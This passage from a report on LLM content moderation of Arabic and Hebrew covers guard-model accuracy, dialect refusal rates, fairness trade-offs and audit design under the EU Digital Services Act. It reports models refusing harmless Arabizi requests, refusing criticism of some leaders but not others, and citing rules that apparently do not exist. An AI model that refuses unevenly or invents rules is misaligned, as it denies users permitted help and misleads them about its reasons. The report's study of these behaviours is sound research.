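| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% |
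| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% |

The choice of filter therefore makes a large difference. However, accuracy scores do not show whether a filter flags too much or too little. If 60% of the responses were safe, a program that labelled everything safe would be 60% accurate, so PolyGuard's result could mean very little. The test also provides little evidence about dialect. The prompts were in six varieties of Arabic, but the chatbots nearly always answered in the standard language. Only 22 responses were in a regional variety, including two in Lebanese and one in Syrian, the closest relatives of Palestinian Arabic.

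Filters do much worse when hostility is indirect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tests how well they separate "implicit hate", which expresses hatred without openly hateful words, from harmless examples. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a conventional toxicity classifier scored 0.56 in Arabic, two sizes of Qwen3Guard scored 0.55 and 0.59, and PolyGuard scored 0.59. In each of the eleven languages, every system either flagged at least 20% of the harmless examples or missed at least 20% of the hateful ones.

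The larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard scored equally on implicit hate, but Qwen3Guard scored 26 points higher on chatbot responses. A platform choosing a filter for veiled threats in Arabic therefore can't rely on the filter's results in a different Arabic test.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces another filter, describes a flaw that could affect both Arabic and Hebrew. In this "script-to-label shortcut", a filter gives a text a higher unsafe score just because it uses a non-Latin script. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 English texts, half of them unsafe, and 100 Hebrew texts, 90 of them unsafe. A filter that treated Hebrew letters as a warning sign would perform better on that data, but it would also flag harmless Hebrew posts. If the Arabic examples were more evenly balanced, Hebrew speakers would have more posts wrongly removed than Arabic speakers, the opposite of what BSR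 found at Meta. HaloGuard's developers designed their training data to avoid this problem.

HaloGuard was scored on two multilingual tests, one from its developers and one external, both made by translating English material. One version averaged 86.1 out of 100 on each, which the developers found reassuring because the tests used different English sources. But translated threats still follow English phrasing, so neither test shows whether the filter correctly classifies *tuqburni*, an Arabic endearment that literally means "you bury me", or a Hebrew insult with no English equivalent.

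### Changing the form of Arabic or the government named

The clearest way to test whether a model treats groups differently is to change one feature of a text and see whether the decision changes. Two experiments from 2026 come close to this, although both concern chatbots' refusals of requests rather than moderation decisions.

*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports how often chatbots refused harmless and harmful requests in several forms of Arabic. These include Levantine, the dialect group that Palestinian Arabic belongs to, and Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals, as many people type it on their phones.

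| Model | Harmless requests refused: standard / Levantine / Arabizi | Harmful requests refused: standard / Levantine / Arabizi |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 11% / 17% / 45% | 95% / 95% / 70% |
| Fanar-9B | 6% / 5% / 3% | 93% / 88% / 44% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16% / 22% / 50% | 94% / 89% / 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% / 6% / 8% | 89% / 77% / 30% |

Most of the models performed somewhat worse in Levantine than in standard Arabic, and much worse in Arabizi. With Arabizi, ALLaM and Llama refused about half of the harmless requests, which resembles over-enforcement, while Fanar and Qwen answered most of the harmful ones, which resembles under-enforcement. If two platforms built moderators on different models, the same Palestinian teenager might have posts removed on one and receive threats on the other. These models are small, and the strongest current ones may handle Arabizi far better.

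The second experiment varied the government being criticised instead of the language. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models by asking them to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it. Some models refused to write a flyer criticising Saudi Arabia's crown prince, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles.

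The researchers could not determine why. The difference might come from the training text, deliberate restrictions or caution about users' safety. Refusing to write a flyer also does not mean that a model would remove someone else's. But the result shows that changing only the name in a request can change a model's response, so it is worth checking whether moderators judge a threat against Israelis as they judge the same threat against Palestinians.

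### Would these models narrow the gap or hide it?

Language models seem most likely to narrow the gap by catching Hebrew violations that platforms now miss. A general language model has already been trained on a great deal of Hebrew, so a platform can start looking for Hebrew threats without first collecting thousands of labelled examples. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and the Oversight Board's other co-chairs also say that moderation may improve in languages with little training data. Even a mediocre model would improve on having no working Hebrew classifier for Instagram comments. How well one would perform in Hebrew is unknown, because the studies by Bazaid and Zubiaga and by Zaghouani, like *SalamahBench*, cover only Arabic.

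The case for language models is weaker when it comes to wrongful removals in Arabic. A language model should be able to tell a complaint about a street from praise for the man it is named after, which a classifier that has learned to react to one word often can't do. But in the sexism study, the language models were the ones that reacted too strongly to a topic. Platforms can partly correct for this by adding examples to the prompt, which raised the models' scores in 35 of 40 settings, and by removing a post only when the model gives "violates" a very high probability. A model that understood every post correctly would still remove more Palestinian than Israeli posts under Meta's rule on dangerous organisations, because the rule applies mostly to non-state groups.

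The sexism study also shows how a model could score equally well in two languages and still treat their speakers unequally. Suppose a platform reports a macro-F1 of 0.80 in both Arabic and Hebrew. The Arabic errors might be mostly wrongful removals, as with GPT-5.6 Terra, and the Hebrew errors mostly missed violations, as when a model doesn't recognise local slang. The company could truthfully say that its system performed equally well in both languages, but Palestinians would still face what BSR described in 2022, censorship in their own language and unchecked threats in Hebrew.

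Measurement may also become less independent of moderation. Meta has said that it is using AI to help estimate the prevalence of violating content, and that its later reports will reflect this. The same model, or a closely related one, could then miss a Hebrew euphemism for expelling Arabs both when moderating posts and when estimating what moderation missed, which would make the published prevalence too low. People who know the language can prevent this by checking a random sample themselves, and Meta has said that experts will continue to evaluate its systems.

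*Algorithmic gatekeepers*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), draws on more than 200 academic papers. It points out that most platforms use a model that someone else built, so a few models influence what people can say on many services. When each company trained its own classifier, a post with a Palestinian idiom that one classifier misclassified might stay up on another platform. If several companies use the same model, the post could be removed from all their platforms. Correcting the shared model would also fix the mistake on all of them, but outsiders would have to persuade its developer, which may not run a social network.

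ECNL also warns that the text used to train these models contains too little protest and dissident speech. This could affect moderation in both languages, since Israeli opponents of the war use vocabulary that is uncommon in mainstream Hebrew news. ECNL's summary includes no measurements for either language.

It sees more promise in using the models to assist people by sorting difficult cases, explaining decisions, speeding up appeals and finding repeated errors. The test results support this preference, since a model that flags too many harmless comments does much less damage if a person who understands the dialect makes the final decision. In the Al-Shifa Hospital case, software rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score. A language model could have identified from the caption that the user was raising awareness and passed the appeal to a reviewer. Meta, by contrast, plans to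 hand over 90% or more of review requests in some categories to the models, although it has promised to keep people in charge of the most complex and serious decisions.

Explanations are useful only if someone checks them. If a moderator's stated reason is that a post "praises a fighter", an Arabic speaker may notice that the man was a baker, while a supervisor who reads only English may be convinced by the fluent explanation. In its study of political criticism, the Oversight Board cautions that the reasons a model gives do not reliably explain its responses. Some models cited rules that, as far as the researchers could tell, did not exist.

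The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists hoped-for benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less distressing work for reviewers, and risks, including bias, invented facts, trouble with sarcasm and coded language, and unreliable performance in crises. The Board requests research on languages with little training data, ways to audit the systems, and comparisons with classifiers and human reviewers. It opened a consultation on these questions in October 2026.

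CyberWell (2026) responded with examples of coded antisemitism. One Instagram video shows Adolf Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz above the text "- 6 million" and a juice-box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. The pun works only in English, so a moderator has to recognise it even when the surrounding caption is in Arabic. CyberWell thinks language models may help platforms enforce their rules at scale, but doubts that they can interpret such posts without enough context or human oversight. It is concerned about hatred that moderators miss, while ECNL worries more about legitimate speech that they remove. If a platform addressed only one of these concerns by making its models more or less cautious across the board, it would make the other problem worse.

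The Board can find out how the languages compare more easily than most, because Meta has given it early, confidential access to the new system. In March, Aswad and colleagues urged Meta to publish its test results so that the public could see how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones". Eight months later, Meta gave only the two global averages in its reply to The Guardian.

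## What kind of audit could show systematic bias?

Even if Meta published separate error figures for Arabic and Hebrew, people could draw opposite conclusions from them, because precision might be the same in both languages while the false positive rate was several times higher in one. Auditors therefore have to decide which measure should be equal across the two languages before they collect any posts, or each side will later choose the one that suits it.

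### Which measure should be equal?

People who post within the rules care most about the false positive rate, targets of threats care most about recall, and people whose posts have just been removed care most about precision, the chance that a removal was right. If the base rates differ between languages, a platform cannot make all three measures equal across them, though that would seem fair, unless it removes no permitted posts.

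To see why, let *p* be the base rate, so that *p* × *N* of a language's *N* posts break the rules. The platform correctly removes recall × *p* × *N* of them. For each correct removal it makes (1 − precision) ÷ precision mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken removals by the (1 − *p*) × *N* permitted posts gives:

False positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

The base rates for Arabic and Hebrew are unknown, so this invented example uses two unnamed languages. The system has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 in both.

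| | Language D | Language E |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Base rate | 10% | 2% |
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 600 | 120 |
| Permitted posts removed | 150 | 30 |
| False positive rate | 1.7% | 0.3% |

A removal is equally likely to be correct in either language, but a permitted post is more than five times as likely to be removed in Language D. The platform could lower Language D's false positive rate to 0.3% and keep its precision at 80%, but it would then remove only about 110 of the 1,000 violations instead of 600. Or it could keep recall at 60% in both languages and let Language E's false positive rate rise to 1.7%, but precision there would fall to 42%. The platform can therefore equalize both precision and false positive rates only by giving users of one language much less protection from violations.

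The formula comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of COMPAS, a program that scores how likely US criminal defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the program's developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct, and 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended. Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ like this, a program with equal precision for both groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal recall.

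Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. One might want a classifier's scores to be well calibrated in each language, permitted posts to get the same average score in both languages, and likewise for posts that break the rules. All three conditions can hold only if the base rates are equal or the classifier predicts perfectly, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is close to true.

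More optimistically, *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) reports that many models can satisfy three fairness constraints at once if people accept a small margin of error between groups. This helps less with moderation, where violations are rare and false positive rates are already small. The false positive rates in the example differ by only 1.4 percentage points, which might fall within such a margin. But per million permitted posts, they mean about 17,000 wrongful removals for one group and 3,000 for the other. Auditors should therefore set the margin as a ratio as well as in percentage points.

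The false positive rate is the most relevant measure for the complaint that a platform silences people who follow its rules, and recall is the most relevant for the complaint that it ignores threats. A company could defend using precision on the grounds that it controls how carefully it removes posts but not how many violations people write. Precision is a reasonable standard for the quality of the company's decisions, but equal precision across languages would not address a complaint of censorship from Language D's speakers.

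Equal overall error rates for two languages can also hide differences within each language, and unequal rates can arise even when the system treats similar posts the same way. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 4% of permitted posts about the war and 0.1% of other permitted posts in both languages. If 30% of permitted posts in one language concern the war and 10% in the other, the overall false positive rates will be 1.3% and 0.5%. Comparing posts within each topic would show equal treatment, while comparing the overall rates would show that one population loses a much larger share of its permitted posts. Auditors should report both comparisons, because the one within topics helps engineers look for a faulty classifier and the overall one shows which population is more affected.

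No list of such comparisons is complete. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that whenever the data for two groups differ, a system can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another one. An auditor who found equal error rates for Arabic and Hebrew, both overall and for posts about the war, might still find unequal rates for short posts or prayers. The theorem doesn't show that a remaining difference matters, and some will be trivial. But it means that auditors can rule out particular biases above a particular size and cannot certify that a system has none.

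### Relabelling random samples

The most direct design starts with two random samples in each language, one of posts the platform removed and one of posts it left up. People who don't know what the platform decided then label every sampled post. The labels and the platform's totals together give all three measures.

Suppose a platform has two million posts in a language and removes 20,000 of them. The panel judges 15% of the sampled removals to be mistakes, which implies 3,000 wrongful removals and a precision of 85%. It finds that 0.5% of the sampled posts still online break the rules, which implies 9,900 missed violations. Recall is 17,000 out of 26,900, or 63%, and the false positive rate is 3,000 out of about 1.97 million, or 0.15%.

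The closest thing to a real audit of this kind is *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), which studied Twitter, now X. It started from all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a 24-hour period beginning on September 21, 2022, each saved about ten minutes after it appeared. The researchers sampled 540,000 original tweets in eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and three native speakers labelled each one under Twitter's own hate speech policy. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

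Because the posts had been saved first, the sample included ones that later disappeared. The main result was that about 80% of hateful tweets stayed online. Of 30,000 random Arabic tweets, 76 were hateful, and 17 of those (22%) had disappeared. In English, 15 of 58 hateful tweets (26%) had disappeared. With so few hateful tweets, the comparison between the two languages is nearly useless, since the margin of error for Arabic alone runs from about 14% to 33%.

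The audit measured false positives less well, because Twitter's records did not show whether the company or the user had deleted a tweet. About 15% of Arabic replies in the random sample had disappeared, but many users may have deleted their own. Only account suspensions were certainly Twitter's doing. An audit with the company's cooperation could avoid this problem by using the company's record of each decision. It could also include posts that software blocks within seconds, which an audit would miss if it collected posts ten minutes after they were published.

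The study did not include Hebrew, and it covered only a single day in September 2022, so it can't show how moderation works during a crisis. An audit of Arabic and Hebrew would need samples from quiet weeks as well as from the first days of an escalation, when platforms lower thresholds and run short of reviewers. BSR recommended that Meta set up a team or procedure to measure both over-enforcement and under-enforcement systematically during crises. Repeated samples would also help distinguish systematic bias from a bug that lasted a week.

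Auditors must also decide which definition of hate speech the panel applies. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) counted attacks on political groups as hateful and found that 1.0% of German tweets were hateful. The later study used tweets from the same day but followed Twitter's policy, and found 0.25%. Political hate made up 66% of the hateful German tweets in *HateDay* and none of the Arabic ones, so the choice of definition changes how the languages compare as well as the rates themselves. An audit of enforcement has to start from the platform's own rule.

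### How many posts are enough?

Suppose auditors want to know whether 10% of removals are mistaken in one language and 15% in the other. They need a sample large enough that they will probably detect a difference of that size if it exists, and will seldom report one that doesn't. Researchers conventionally accept an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the "power" of the test) and a 5% chance of a false alarm (its "significance level"). If *a* and *b* are the two error rates, the number of posts needed from each language is roughly:

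*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For rates of 10% and 15%, this is 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 posts per language. Smaller differences require many more:

| Error rates to tell apart | Posts needed per language |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 10% and 15% | About 680 |
| 10% and 12% | About 3,800 |
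| 0.1% and 0.2% | About 23,500 |

The last row shows how much work it would take auditors to measure false positive rates directly from a random sample of permitted posts. Sampling removals and using the platform's totals, as in the example with two million posts, takes much less work, which is one reason those totals matter so much.

Auditors need about 680 posts for each separate comparison. Two languages, three rules and two periods make 12 groups, or about 8,200 posts, and labeling each post three times would require nearly 25,000 labels. That is feasible, since the Twitter audit involved 1.6 million. But at a 5% significance level, 20 comparisons would produce an average of one false alarm by chance even if the platform treated everyone identically, so auditors should name their main comparisons in advance.

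### Why missed violations are harder to count

To measure recall, auditors have to find violations among the posts still online, where violations are rare. At the rate in the Twitter audit, collecting 680 hateful Arabic tweets would have meant labelling about 270,000 random ones. Labelling mistakes can also outnumber real violations. If a panel wrongly marked 0.5% of permitted tweets as hateful, a sample of 30,000 would contain about 150 false cases and 76 real ones.

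A weighted sample is more efficient. Auditors use a classifier to rank the posts, take a larger share of the high-scoring ones, and then correct for the oversampling. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score, although no classifier was accurate enough to remove tweets by itself. Suppose a million posts are still online and 2,000 of them are violations, half of which are in the top 3.2%. A random sample of 10,000 posts would contain about 20 violations. If auditors instead took 5,000 posts from the top 3.2% and 5,000 from the rest, they would find about 156 violations in the first group and five in the second.

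The estimated total is still rough because each violation found in the second group stands for 194 posts, compared with 6.4 in the first. If the second group had contained two violations instead of five, the estimate would fall from about 2,000 to 1,400, and with nine it would rise to about 2,700. Weighted sampling provides plenty of missed violations to study, but it can't remove the uncertainty about those that the classifier ranks low. This uncertainty would be greatest in the language with the weaker classifier, and for veiled threats and new slang. Auditors can reduce it by adding searches based on user reports or on terms that native speakers suggest, provided they record each post's chance of selection.

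An audit can also weight posts by how many people saw them, which gives a better picture of what users encounter. A threat with 100,000 views then counts for more than one with ten. The Twitter audit included samples weighted by likes, replies and shares for this purpose. It found no sign that Twitter was more likely to remove hateful tweets that got more attention.

### Pairs of posts that differ in one respect

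Random samples show how often errors happen in each language but not why, because Arabic and Hebrew posts differ in subject, tone and audience. Auditors can isolate a cause by submitting pairs of posts that differ in only one respect, such as the language or the group under attack. The full set of pairs needs to vary both, as in this table of invented removal rates for the same threat.

| | Threat against Israelis | Threat against Palestinians |
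|---|---|---|
| Written in Arabic | 80% | 70% |
| Written in Hebrew | 50% | 40% |

If auditors tested only the most common combinations, Arabic threats against Israelis and Hebrew threats against Palestinians, they would find a 40-point gap but could not tell whether it came from the language or the target. The full table shows that 30 points come from the language and 10 from the target. More Hebrew training data might close the language gap but would not necessarily affect the target gap.

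An audit that uses pairs also needs fewer posts than one that uses random samples, because pairs that get the same decision cancel out. Suppose auditors submit 500 pairs, and in 70 of them the platform removes only one version. If the platform treated both languages equally, about 35 of those removals would be in Arabic and 35 in Hebrew. A split of 50 to 20 would happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand audits.

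In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, by sending them about five million queries containing test sentences. They could see only the services' answers. The services often treated the name of a group as a sign of hate speech. They flagged too many harmless texts about Jewish, Muslim, Black and LGBTQIA+ people, and too much speech that argued against hatred, while missing hatred expressed indirectly. The same service could therefore restrict ordinary posts by both Jews and Muslims. The audit covered services that any website can buy, and Meta's internal classifiers may behave differently.

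Results on test sentences don't predict how a system performs on real posts. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues compared models using average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. The models averaged 87.2% on crafted test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on a random day of tweets. In Arabic, the best model scored 89.6% on the test sentences and 10.2% on the random tweets. Part of the drop occurs because precision falls when violations are rare. But the models also confused hatred with ordinary swearing, which is far more common on a real platform than in test sets.

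Translation can also make test posts unequal, because a word that makes a threat frightening in Hebrew may sound stilted in Arabic. A translation into standard Arabic would also not test how Palestinian dialect is moderated. It would be better for native speakers to write each version from the same brief, and for others to confirm that the two are equally severe. Auditors also have to avoid swaps that change the correct decision under Meta's rules, such as replacing "Hamas" with "the Israeli army" in a sentence of praise.

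### Test accounts

Testing a classifier on sentences doesn't show what the platform then does with a post, which might stay up but disappear from search results. Auditors can test the whole process by posting from accounts they control, as The Markup did on Instagram with photographs from the war.

The main limit on using test accounts is ethical, because researchers can post a prayer or a news photograph but should not post realistic threats where the people threatened might read them. Test accounts are therefore much better suited to finding wrongful removals than missed violations. The platform may also treat new accounts without friends or a history differently from established ones, and it may flag several accounts as spam if they post the same picture.

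Posts from the same account are not independent, either. If Instagram has restricted an account, all its posts may do badly. Suppose 68 accounts publish ten posts each, and results within an account have a correlation of 0.2. Statisticians would divide the 680 posts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, so the test would provide about as much information as 243 independent posts. Using more accounts with fewer posts each would solve the problem, but platforms make it difficult to create hundreds of fake accounts, and their rules may forbid it.

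### Appeals, thresholds and reviewers

Appeals are the easiest evidence to collect because the company has already reviewed the posts. But the number of reversals depends on how often users appeal and how often they win, as well as on how many posts were wrongly removed. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts in each of two languages. If users in one language appeal 10% of them and win half the time, there will be 50 reversals. If users in the other appeal 30% and win 80% of the time, there will be 240.

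The number of reversals also changes when appealing becomes easier. Under pressure from EU regulators, Meta has promised its European users simpler ways to challenge decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. If reversals rise afterwards, that might only mean that more people are appealing. To make appeals useful as evidence, auditors could add a random sample of removals that nobody appealed and a sample of rejected appeals, then have a new panel review them all.

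Other auditors might compare how the company has set up its systems instead of examining individual posts. For each language, they would list the active classifiers, their thresholds, the number of reviewers working and the dialects those reviewers know. BSR's review came closest to this when it compared the classifiers Meta had for the two languages. Such a comparison can prove unequal treatment, but not how many people it affected. If the auditors also had a labelled sample of posts, they could score it at each threshold and count the additional mistakes.

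Staff numbers need a similar adjustment for workload. Tonneau and colleagues used the moderator numbers X reported in 2023 to simulate a system in which a classifier ranks tweets and people review the highest-scoring ones. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most engagement with hateful German tweets, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result because it had more tweets and less accurate classifiers. With the reported staff, Arabic was "effectively unmoderated". A company could therefore have the same number of reviewers for two languages and still protect their users very unequally.

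### When the panels disagree

All of these designs except the comparison of settings require someone to decide which posts break the rules. The Arabic annotators in the Twitter audit agreed only moderately (kappa 0.43), although that audit did not focus on posts about this conflict. The researchers planted known examples in each batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the batch if an annotator missed any, which catches carelessness but not a shared political view. The first author then checked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful. This makes labels more consistent, but in an audit of this conflict it would let one person decide most of the disputed posts.

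It would be more informative to have separate Palestinian and Israeli panels label every post and to publish the results under each. In this invented example, both panels have labelled the same removals:

| Rule | Panel | Arabic removals judged mistaken | Hebrew removals judged mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Palestinian | 22% | 11% |
| Threats | Israeli | 18% | 10% |
| Praise for listed groups | Palestinian | 45% | 15% |
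| Praise for listed groups | Israeli | 10% | 20% |

For threats, both panels find more mistakes in Arabic. They disagree about how many, but neither side could easily blame the finding on the other's politics. For praise, the panels disagree about which language has more mistakes, so the audit would not have shown that the platform was biased against either language. Averaging the two panels would hide this disagreement and suggest that 27.5% of Arabic removals under the rule on praise were mistaken, a figure neither panel supports.

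Some of the disagreement will be about the rule itself, so the panels should judge separately whether each post breaks the platform's rule and whether the platform ought to remove it, as the annotators did for Magdy and colleagues. To judge whether a post breaks the rule, they need the same policy and list of banned organisations that the platform's own reviewers use. Without the list, a panel can't tell whether Meta has misapplied its rule on praise.

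Recruiting the panels would be difficult. The Israeli panel needs people who understand Palestinian dialect well, and the Palestinian panel needs people who read Hebrew well, so neither will be typical of its society. Still, labels based on machine translation would be worse. It would help to include Palestinian citizens of Israel, residents of Gaza and the West Bank, and Israelis of different political views, and to report how much members of the same panel disagreed. Auditors can hide the platform's decision and the author's name from panelists, but not the language of the post.

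### What European law requires, and what companies keep private

The strongest legal requirement to publish error rates is in the European Union's Digital Services Act. Article 42, which Prighter's *Transparency reporting obligations* reproduces, applies to platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. They must report at least every six months how accurate their automated moderation is and how many people moderate content, broken down by the official languages of the member states. Neither Arabic nor Hebrew is among these 24 languages, so Meta has to publish accuracy figures for Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but not for Arabic.

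Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports to use a common template, covering the second half of 2025. Of eight large platforms, only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. X covered seven, while TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat reported by country instead of by language. These were the overall figures for four of the platforms:

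| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is a poor measure of moderation when violations are rare. Facebook reported accuracy that rounded to 100% even though it missed nearly half of the violations. If one post in 200 broke the rules, missing 48% of violations would reduce accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. YouTube reported 99% accuracy with recall close to zero. X's recall of 99% is hard to reconcile with the Twitter audit, in which about 80% of hateful tweets stayed online, though the two figures cover different years and kinds of content. Reporting by language is therefore useful only if companies also explain how they drew their samples and who labelled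 them.

The Act also created a public database in which platforms record each moderation decision and its reason. The eight platforms added 630 million entries in six months. The entries don't include the posts, so researchers can count decisions but can't judge whether they were right. Trujillo and colleagues also found that Facebook and Instagram classed none of their decisions in the database as fully automated, although their own reports described extensive automated moderation. An auditor therefore could not rely on the database to tell the classifiers' mistakes from those of human reviewers.

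Large platforms must also publish yearly assessments of the risks they create, including risks to freedom of expression, along with reports by outside auditors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these documents as long, legalistic and often hard to understand, and introduces a searchable library of them. Companies may remove confidential information from the public versions, and details that would weaken their security or harm users. The European Commission and the national regulator still receive the full text, so they may know things about a platform's systems that independent researchers do not.

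Researchers have had a new way to request platforms' internal data since October 29, 2025, when detailed access rules took effect, according to CRC's *Technical conditions and procedures*. They must first pass vetting. The data must help them study systemic risks in the EU or what platforms do about them, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Coimisiún na Meán, the regulator in Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters, adds that requests must be limited in scope, necessary and proportionate.

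A request for every Arabic and Hebrew post from Israel, the West Bank and Gaza would probably fail those tests. A narrower request might succeed, such as one for a random sample of removed and untouched Arabic and Hebrew posts that people in France and Germany wrote or saw during an escalation. The researchers could argue that wrongful removals restrict expression in Europe and that missed incitement endangers European Jews and Muslims. The results would not necessarily apply to Gaza, where the dialect, subjects and thresholds may differ. The Act has a separate route for publicly accessible data, but it would not cover posts that a platform has already deleted.

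Digital-rights organisations want companies to go further voluntarily. EFF recommends regular audits for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025), based on a discussion among its members, calls for transparency about error rates and for public moderation datasets and model evaluations wherever possible.

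Meta still withholds most of what an audit of Arabic and Hebrew moderation would need: the text of removed posts, the number of posts and removals in each language, classifier scores, past thresholds and the full list of banned organisations. There are good reasons not to publish some of this. Removed posts can identify people who might face arrest or revenge, and anyone who knew the threshold could reword a threat to score just below it. These risks justify making auditors work under confidentiality agreements on Meta's own computers, but they don't apply to totals or error rates for a whole language. Meta would also have to keep the posts until the audit. BSR asked it to find ways of keeping some deleted content that it has no legal duty to preserve, because users might need it in future legal proceedings. Auditors would need a random sample of everything Meta removes, including harmless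 posts that would be of no use in court.
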